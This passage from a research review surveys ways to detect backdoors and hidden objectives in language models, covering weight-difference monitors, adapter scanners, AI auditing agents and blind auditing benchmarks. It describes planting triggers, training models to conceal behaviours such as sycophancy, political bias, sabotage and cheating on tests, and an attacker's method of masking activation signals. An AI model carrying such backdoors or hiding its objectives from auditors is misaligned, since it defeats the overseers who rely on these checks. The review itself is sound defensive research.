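The claim holds up fairly well for fixed outputs. The inspector only has to suspect that the backdoor gives much the same answer to every question, and the test would work whatever sentence the attacker chose. To find a backdoor that produces insecure code, the inspector has to suspect that specific behaviour. Neither test would be likely to detect a trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests, because neither includes such requests. An inspector could add more tests, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, but each would cover only behaviours someone had thought of and would add false alarms.

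Ahmed and Wang (2026) accept this limitation in CodeScan, their scanner for code-writing models. To use it, the inspector must name the types of vulnerability to look for. They argue that methods relying on consistent wording don't work for code, because programs that do the same thing can look quite different.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* goes further and argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Ordinary models already have many behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes the language of the answer. A search for any large change in behaviour would turn up many harmless instructions like this.

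Microsoft's scanner partly avoids this problem by testing only strings that the model has leaked. An inspector who tried arbitrary text would soon find instructions, such as "reply only with OK", that make even a clean model give the same answer to every question. Such an instruction is less likely to be among the most common motifs in leaked training data, although the phrase about biology shows that a harmless string can come close to the threshold.

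### Backdoors that leak little

The scanner depends on the model having memorised a recognisable trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers, but say attackers can also use triggers that vary or depend on context. If someone writes a backdoor directly into the weights without training, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

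In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the premise on their Harry Potter model, which replies to obsessive messages about the books with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. They drew 512 random samples from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 samples would have been related if the samples had reflected the fine-tuning data.

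The experiment didn't run the whole scanner. Its samples were only 30 tokens long and all used the same sampling settings, so the scanner's 510 runs might leak more. But the second step looks for recurring strings, and obsessive messages about Harry Potter can use many different words, so even dozens of leaked messages might not yield a usable motif.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The same researchers propose a method that doesn't rely on memorised text. The inspector takes a clean public model, preferably one related to the suspect, and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts until its activations resemble the suspect's. If h_l(x) is the residual stream at the final token of prompt x in layer l, the training minimises

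Σ_l ‖h_l^reference(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²,

averaged over the prompts. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The inspector then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ. One score adds up 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors over all the layers, so it depends on their directions and not their lengths.

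Prompts related to the trigger can score highly without setting off the backdoor. In the Harry Potter model, a group of ordinary prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three. Another model favours redistributive policies only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy view. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer both scored about three standard deviations above average, which would give an inspector a hint about each half of the trigger.

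Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models, eight of them with backdoors, on 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored the rankings with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first and lower when irrelevant groups rank above them. For the top ten groups, rankings by cosine similarity scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on the backdoored models, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. On a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, though none set off the backdoor.

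The result is a list of topics for a person to investigate. Even a clean model will have some prompts at the top of its list, and the experiments don't give a false positive rate for detecting backdoored models. Most of the 518 groups were general, but the researchers deliberately included a few close to the triggers. A language model generated the prompts and judged which groups were relevant.

The method also needs a suitable clean model. Using a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models lowered the score for the top ten places from between 0.54 and 0.62 to at most 0.13. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there may be no related prompts to find. On two models with such triggers, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harmful things, which revealed that someone had tampered with refusals but not what the trigger was.

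An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model and concluded that hiding the signal weakens the backdoor. In one run, though, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st of 518 and its score dropped just below the researchers' threshold for an outlier. Some attackers might accept a backdoor that works about half the time if it is much harder to find.

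### Searching with a known objective

Trigger recovery remains difficult even when the inspector knows what the backdoor does. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the backdoor makes it stop refusing requests, give negative answers, label harmful requests as safe or disparage a particular person. The inspector knows which of these behaviors to look for and has the weights, but has no training data, reference model or trigger.

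Microsoft's researchers first tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that uses gradients to choose promising token swaps, then tests them. It never recovered a planted trigger, and neither did variants aimed more directly at the suspected behaviour. The searches instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that bypass a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

A simpler test did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor and in the top three in 17. But the researchers already knew the trigger and included it among the candidates. An inspector who didn't know it could try every token in a vocabulary to find a one-token trigger such as "pls", which many of these models use,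 but couldn't try every sequence of five tokens.

Even when the trigger is in the pool, many other tokens could look just as suspicious. In a backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so many tokens worked that the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is abnormal, and an inspector could reject it without finding the trigger.

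To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the input affects the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusal. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

They expected a planted trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism and so reduce σ₁ more than an ordinary jailbreak would. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the planted triggers. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that a version of this method recovered the trigger 42% of the time in its experiments, compared with 0% for GCG. The method can only find a trigger that is among the candidates.

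Hughes and colleagues did not test Microsoft's scanner, but they note that it assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, whereas some of their triggers appear at random positions or have no fixed wording. Poisoned examples also make up at most 10% of the fine-tuning data for their models, compared with half for Microsoft's, so their benchmark would be a good test of how much the scanner depends on heavy poisoning.

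Some of their backdoors respond to a whole concept. After training on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, one Llama model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. This makes the backdoor easier to set off by chance, but an inspector could not identify the trigger from any single string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals. They learned vectors that produce the backdoored action when added to the model's activations, then compared them with sparse autoencoder features to identify the triggering concept. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

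## Signs of tampering in the weights themselves

Searching for a trigger requires running the model, and fails if the inspector never tries anything close enough to the trigger. An inspector can instead examine the weights for traces left by inserting the backdoor. Weight statistics sometimes worked very well in the TrojAI programme, where detectors could learn from labelled models much like the ones under test. For a language model downloaded from a public repository, detection depends heavily on whether the inspector also has a trusted copy of the original.

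### Subtracting the base model

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, assume that the inspector has a fine-tuned model and its base model, but none of the fine-tuning data. Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts one set of weights from the other. For a single weight matrix,

ΔW = W_post − W_base.

If the matrix receives an activation vector a, fine-tuning has changed its output by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra, rewrites the difference as a sum:

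ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is the direction in the input that the term responds to, u is the direction it adds to the output, and the singular value σ sets its strength. The strongest terms come first, so the first few describe the largest changes.

A small example, with semicolons separating the rows, shows what this gives the inspector:

W_base = [0 1; 2 1], W_post = [0 4; 2.1 1], ΔW = [0 3; 0.1 0].

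The strongest term has σ₁ = 3, v₁ = (0, 1) and u₁ = (1, 0), and the other has a strength of only 0.1. Given the input (1, 0), the fine-tuned matrix produces (0, 2.1) instead of (0, 2), a small change. Given (1, 1), it produces (4, 3.1) instead of (1, 3). If only a trigger makes the second input number large, the backdoor works by adding a multiple of u₁ to the output, and the inspector can calculate u₁ without seeing the trigger.

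In each layer, WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices through which attention and the feed-forward network write to the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan assume that these directions correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning.

### Monitoring a model in use

The method's best results come from monitoring a model while people use it. For each direction, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between that direction and the model's activations on ordinary conversations. It flags a conversation if any token's similarity falls outside one of these ranges, then widens the range to include it.

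This rule has a predictable false positive rate. If n conversations all come from the same ordinary source, the latest is no more likely than any other to set the highest or lowest value for a given direction, so the chance that it does either is about 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false positive is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

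Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They also tested three models after "unlearning", which is training meant to erase particular knowledge, to see whether the monitor flagged questions about the erased topics.

| What fine-tuning did | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
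| Backdoor by LoRA, several triggers in one model | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful content in general | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The paper's summary gives 93% to 100% for all nine backdoor set-ups, which leaves out the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor did worse in that case because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats, so the normal range already covered them. The result was much better with other trigger words.

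On the five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, a rival method that uses only inputs and outputs caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. In one of those models, the researchers also tried probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, as in Anthropic's work on sleeper agents. The probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, whereas one of the directions from the weights did. WeightWatch monitors all its directions at once, so nobody has to know in advance which one matters.

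The claim is only that the monitor catches a trigger "on first sight". A flagged conversation widens the range counted as normal, so a second use of the same trigger could go unflagged unless somebody acts on the first alarm.

The directions can also undo some of the fine-tuning. Steering with them restored about 77% of the original performance on a biology test, and 39% on a cybersecurity test, in the model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. At least some of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights.

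### Auditing a model before release

An inspector can calculate the directions before deployment, without any data. But every fine-tuned model has them, and it's impossible to tell from the numbers alone which ones are signs of tampering. To interpret the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the transcripts with the highest and lowest similarity to it, and GPT-5.1 described ten of each in at most ten words. This produced about 1,000 to 1,200 descriptions per model.

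Descriptions of refusals made up 5.5% of the total for Llama and 5.4% for Qwen, but only 1.6% for OLMo. Qwen had 26 directions that mentioned emoji, while Llama had two and OLMo one. Only Qwen had directions about politics, mostly from Chinese political essays. All three models had at least one direction for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which the researchers had not expected.

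They then checked some of these findings against the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirmed Qwen's preference, but OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama even though it had fewer emoji directions. The number of directions is therefore at best a rough guide to behaviour.

OLMo's developers had published its fine-tuning data, which allowed another check. Midjourney prompts did appear in about 0.1% of the examples. Political content appeared in 1.7% to 3.7%, yet no direction's description mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political content may not have changed the model's behaviour much. The ten-word summaries could also have missed it.

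This kind of audit can find behaviours related to subjects that people ordinarily discuss. In the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, many of the extreme transcripts were about Harry Potter. A backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string is harder to find because, as Zhong and Raghunathan say, the audit cannot detect a backdoor if no transcript contains the trigger. The audit therefore needs some conversations that include the trigger, whereas the monitor needs ordinary conversations without it.

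### Scanning adapters

Many people who share fine-tuned models publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that a user adds to a base model. Most adapters come from LoRA, which writes the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain only 131,072. The file is convenient for an inspector because it consists of the difference that WeightWatch has to calculate.

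*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to classify adapters from their raw weights. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, its accuracy was 98% to 100% on attacks that also appeared in its training set. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduced each adapter to only 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, and fitted a simple classifier to them.

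Most of the five numbers describe the singular values. A backdoor links one trigger to one response, so the researchers expected a few strong terms to dominate its update. One of their measures is the share of the strongest term,

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r).

E is 0.7 for singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, and 0.25 for four equal values. Another measure, the entropy of the shares, is 0.94 in the uneven case and 1.39 in the even one.

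Each of the three model families had its own classifier, trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested on 50 of each. All three classifiers labeled every test adapter correctly. With only 50 clean test adapters per family, though, the 95% upper confidence bound on each classifier's false positive rate is 5.8%. The backdoored test adapters also had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the training adapters, so the test shows little about whether the classifiers would detect unfamiliar attacks.

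The weights sometimes also revealed the backdoors' target behaviour, which was to make the model write "HACKED". When the researchers mapped the strongest direction of one Llama matrix to vocabulary tokens, a token from that word ranked about fifth on average if 5% of the training data was poisoned. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20.

#### Unfamiliar attacks

An inspector may not have examples of an attack to train a detector on. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, therefore trained detectors on three kinds of attack and tested them on a fourth. Their own detector calculates statistics like those above for each attention head in every layer. Averaged over the four attacks, it had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.840 for PEFTGuard and 0.468 for a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method that uses five numbers instead of 20.

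The comparison was not entirely fair to either rival. PEFTGuard processes so much raw data that it completed less than three passes through the training set in the 24 hours allowed, while Z-PEFT finished in half an hour. In a separate experiment, the five-number method scored only 0.41 to 0.64 on three attacks that were in its training set, so unfamiliar attacks do not fully explain its failure. Perfect results on one collection of adapters evidently may not carry over to another, even for known attacks.

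Z-PEFT also did poorly on cases unlike its training data. When the researchers trained it on a broader mixture, it scored 0.635 on an unfamiliar backdoor planted through a set of instructions called Alpaca. On adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA missing from the training set, it scored 0.263, which means its ranking was mostly reversed, as with some of the linear probes.

Pitzalis and colleagues also set the threshold for their accuracy figures using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which an inspector would not know. Neither they nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested against an attacker who trains an adapter to have normal-looking singular values.

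#### Larger models

Lelle (2026) found in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that changing the base model's size alone can stop a weight statistic from detecting backdoors. His adapters turn a Qwen model into a filter that labels prompts as injections or harmless. After the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, the backdoored versions label an injection as harmless.

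Lelle measured the size of the update to each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation over all 196 matrices. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this standard deviation perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was about 0.65 for 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, and none of the 19 statistics he tried exceeded 0.70.

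Two clean adapters differ even if their training data is the same, because the random seed sets their starting weights and the order of their training examples. In the smaller model, poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. In the larger one, the shift was only about a quarter of the standard deviation, so variation from the seed obscured it. The larger model also needed fewer poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, 15 compared with 23.

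Running the adapters worked better. Lelle put various phrases before a set of injections and looked for any phrase that made the filter miss unusually many of them. In a first test, a threshold chosen on the smaller model correctly classified the larger model's adapters, though only one of them was clean. But the method still depended on a good guess about the trigger. Lelle's phrases included other RFC references, to which the backdoor also responds. Without them, the test missed some weakly backdoored adapters on the smaller model, and one of its two measures failed altogether on a trigger made of common words.

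All these scanners need the adapter as a separate file. If someone merges it into the base model and publishes only the result, an inspector needs the original base model to recover the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model. This approach detected every triggered prompt on some models and did little better than chance on others.

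### Edited neurons with no original to compare

Zeng and colleagues tested whether inspectors could recognise tampering without a reference model. They altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons in each of 114 models and also collected 103 unedited public models. The edited models were all variants of three base models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

#### AI agents as auditors

The researchers first asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to check models for tampering. Each audit ran in a fresh session, and the auditor had two hours to inspect one complete model. It could study the weights and run the model, but it had no reference weights and no information about the attack, the trigger or where to look. It had to classify the model as tampered with, clean or undetermined.

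| Auditor | Models inspected | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Both auditors were usually right when they reported tampering. Astra flagged 84 models, 83 of which had been edited, and Opus flagged 66, 64 of which had been edited. Astra never declared a model clean. This is defensible, since failing to find an edit doesn't prove there is none, but it leaves a buyer with no verdict on almost every unedited model. Opus did declare some models clean, but 47 of those 143 had been edited.

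Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes the threat as "detectable by frontier agents". That is true of most of the edited models, but a buyer who relied on Opus would have accepted four in ten of them. Each auditor inspected each model only once, so the results don't show how much verdicts would vary between sessions.

In an exploratory trial with an older model, Claude Opus 5, the auditor found all seven altered neurons in one model and recovered part of the hidden command. This result is less impressive than it looks, because an example in the auditor's instructions happened to name one of the altered neurons. The auditor also reported tampering in a second session, when it was given the same instructions and the unedited model. It had mistaken an attention sink, a common quirk in which attention concentrates on an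 uninformative token, for an attacker's work.

#### A classifier with five measurements

AI agents are slow and their reasoning varies, so Zeng and colleagues also built a fixed test. It takes five measurements from one layer of a model and combines them by logistic regression into a probability that somebody has edited the model. Three measure traces that this kind of edit should leave, such as a neuron with unusually large output weights. The other two came from an AI model's analysis and compare the sizes of each neuron's weights with those of its neighbours in the layer.

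The researchers trained the classifier on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited. Using all five measurements, it caught 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The three measurements based on the edit's design caught 28 when used alone, also with 3 false alarms, while the two from the AI analysis caught 32 but produced 10 false alarms.

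These rates are uncertain because there were so few test models. The 95% confidence interval is about 77% to 98% for the detection rate and about 2% to 26% for the false positive rate.

#### What the error rates would mean for a model hub

As with TrojAI's detectors, most alarms would be false if edited models were rare. Suppose that a hub hosts 10,000 models and that somebody has edited 10 of them. At the classifier's measured rates, it would raise:

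true alarms = 10 × 0.914 ≈ 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.0968 ≈ 967

Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of them to be correct.

An alarm would still raise the chance that a model was edited from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 107, so the hub could use the classifier to decide which models deserve a slower audit. If Astra then inspected the 976 flagged models and made its errors independently of the classifier, it would report about 7 of the edited ones and 9 of the clean ones, and a human expert could examine those 16.

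That calculation is optimistic because both methods look for unusual neurons, so a clean but unusual model could well trigger both. Astra's false positive rate is also based on only one mistake in 103 clean models. But running Astra on all 10,000 models would take up to 20,000 hours of sessions and, at the same rates, produce about 97 false alarms alongside the 7 correct ones.

### Other kinds of edit

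The 66 test models closely resembled the training models. The 114 edited models come from six combinations of base model and trigger type, with 19 models in each. Within a combination, 18 of the 19 alter the same neurons and differ only in the settings used to tune the edit. The researchers divided the models at random, so nearly every edited model in the test set had very similar models in the training set. The experiment would have been more convincing if they had held out one base model entirely, as Pitzalis and colleagues held out one attack at a time.

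A different kind of edit might leave none of the traces that the classifier measures. The classifier examines a single layer, so a change elsewhere would not affect the score. Zeng and colleagues prove that the altered neurons must have large weights in the most compact form of their edit, given some conditions on how strongly each neuron acts. But the bound for any single neuron weakens as the edit is spread across more neurons. They suggest testing other families of edits as a next step.

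This classifier would probably have more trouble detecting ordinary fine-tuning, which can spread a backdoor over millions of small changes without producing an outlying neuron. The adapter scanners look for unusual patterns in a fine-tuning update, but a model with a few overwritten neurons may not come with one. A hub would therefore need both kinds of detector, and would get false alarms from each.

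AI auditors might adapt better, because nobody has to tell them which measurement to make. The experiment doesn't test this, since all the edited models contained the same kind of edit.

### What Microsoft recommends

Many of these problems are easier to solve if the inspector has the original model. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs compare each model with the base model its publisher declares. Their edit makes large changes to a few neurons, while legitimate fine-tuning and compression make small changes to most of the weights. If the publisher claims to have changed nothing, any difference is suspicious. The comparison doesn't help if the declared base model is compromised.

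They also want hubs and vendors to audit weights with AI agents, test their agent platforms against backdoored models, and show a model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it. Cryptographic signatures can establish who published a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether it was safe to begin with. Hubs should also state that a model which passes an audit may still be unsafe.

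The advice for companies and individual users is to prefer official releases with a traceable history and not to treat a model's popularity as evidence of safety. Several other measures assume that a backdoor has got through. Users should keep credentials and sensitive files out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, log its commands and network traffic, and require a person's approval before it runs a consequential command. A triggered agent might still write the attacker's command, but it would have less to steal and someone would have a chance to stop it.

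## Blind audits of models with hidden objectives

The detectors described so far look for fairly specific features, such as a trigger string or a neuron with unusually large weights, but a hidden objective may involve neither. Researchers use blind audits, also called auditing games, to test whether auditors can still find such an objective. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour and to deny it when asked. Auditors who don't know what was hidden then try to find it.

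In the best-known blind audit, in 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models while concealing that it did so, then asked four teams of people to investigate it. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human judges, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The scores are systematically biased, so an answer can get a high score without being good. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes the experiment.

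*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in a blind audit found the model's hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the audit, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting the active features.

Four attempts on one model are too few to establish how often such an audit would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in four attempts is 19% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the audit, because they now know the answer. Researchers have therefore turned to AI agents, which start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that the researchers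 had planted in test models.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is a much larger collection of test models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training methods for each, to make 56 models. Some of the models flatter every user. Others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, invent citations about AI safety, or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Most of these behaviours are single habits, whereas the objective in Anthropic's audit linked dozens of habits.

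Each recipe combines one of two ways to teach a behaviour with one of two ways to train the model not to admit to it. The researchers taught the behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model to conceal it with either supervised fine-tuning, which used only examples of successful concealment, or KTO, which also penalised examples in which the model had admitted the behaviour. KTO made the models harder to question.

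The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the suspect model and, in all but the baseline condition, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers audited each model 16 times with each of 13 tool set-ups.

Some tools sample text from the suspect in ways that its training against disclosure may not cover. Prefilling writes the first words of the suspect's answer and lets it continue. User sampling makes it write the user's side of the conversation, and text completion gives it raw text without the chat template. Each of these also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second AI model writes many varied inputs and the agent receives all the results. Petri, an automated auditing program, supplies transcripts of test conversations.

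| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The five white-box tools in the comparison are honesty steering, a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles (the last two are explained below). On models trained with documents and supervised concealment, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and the same concealment, and they lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points on the KTO models.

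How a model was trained affected audit success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and with KTO. In that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 83% to 87% of audits on the models trained with documents. Its overall rate was 58%, which implies an average of about 31% on the other models. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will write similar ones when given raw text to continue, much as Microsoft's scanner gets fine-tuned models to repeat their training data. A model that acquired its objective another way might have no such documents to repeat.

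Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would flag a clean one. An agent with ten guesses can succeed even if nine are wrong. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that included clean models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the researchers had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage, and two benign models are too few to estimate a false positive rate.

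### From a feature to a diagnosis

One AuditBench behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the easiest group, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder.

The tool ran the audited model on 50 general questions that an investigator might ask, recorded the activations at layer 50, and listed the 50 most active features at each token. Most such lists are noise, so another language model discarded the positions where the features had no common theme. The remaining features included some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, although none of the questions were about these topics. The agent then questioned the audited model about AI policy until it found that the model was selectively biased against regulating AI, which it gave as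 its diagnosis.

The agent used the features to decide what to ask about, then found its evidence in the conversation. Other tools worked better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion. This example also makes the tools look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers developed them using this model and 11 others.

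No white-box tool helped with the model that only praises Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the audited model writes the user's messages, exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the training method. The model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

### Evidence that agents fail to use

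Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce the right evidence without improving the audit. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often neglected their tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Agents that had prefilling tended to supply opening words the audited model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions did better partly because they generated varied inputs, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

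Tools could also mislead an agent. A model steered towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model they were auditing about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised.

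Finally, an agent could have good evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion from it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents reported it as sycophancy.

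A stronger agent might make fewer of these mistakes, and better tools also help. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an agent with improved honesty steering succeeded about 83% to 91% of the time on the models trained with documents, compared with 42% to 44% for an agent without steering. These rates match or slightly exceed those of scaffolded text completion, but they cover only the half of AuditBench on which black-box tools already did well.

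### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box methods on the narrower task of finding one fact that a model uses but denies knowing. They trained three kinds of test model. The first gives hints about a secret word without stating it. The second follows an extra instruction written in the prompt in Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. The third answers questions as if it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it. The auditor was a smaller language model that was told in advance what kind of secret to look for.

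One white-box method was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. This ranks tokens by how likely the model would be to output them if it stopped at that layer. When the auditor asked one model about the user's gender, the model's reply was that it had no information, but the logit lens showed words associated with women.

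For sparse autoencoders, the researchers had to choose a few informative features from thousands. They scored each feature f by

score(f) = (average activation of f on the selected tokens) × log(1/d_f),

where d_f is how frequently the feature is active in a large body of text. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 18.4. One with an activation of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 6.9.

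When the models used their secrets to answer ordinary prompts, white-box information usually improved the auditor's guesses compared with reading the conversation alone. The same information from the original models, which hadn't been trained to have secrets, generally didn't help, so the improvement came from the secret. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, white-box methods still helped with the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Black-box prefilling, which begins the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:", worked better and uncovered both more than 90% of the time. Almost no method recovered the secret word.

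Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without computing the secret, so the activations don't contain it. White-box methods are therefore more useful when the model is doing something that depends on the secret. Even then, an auditor can sometimes work out the secret from the answers alone.

An earlier draft of the paper reported much better white-box results for the secret word. The researchers had not yet mixed unrelated conversations into the training data, and the models' activations had become biased towards their secrets. The final version used ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data, and the white-box methods lost most of their success.

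### Activation oracles

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders produce lists that someone has to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by adding a LoRA adapter to a copy of the model whose activations it reads.

The question to the oracle contains one placeholder token for each activation vector. If h is the oracle's own residual stream at a placeholder, just after its second layer, and v is the vector from the suspect, the oracle continues with

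h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

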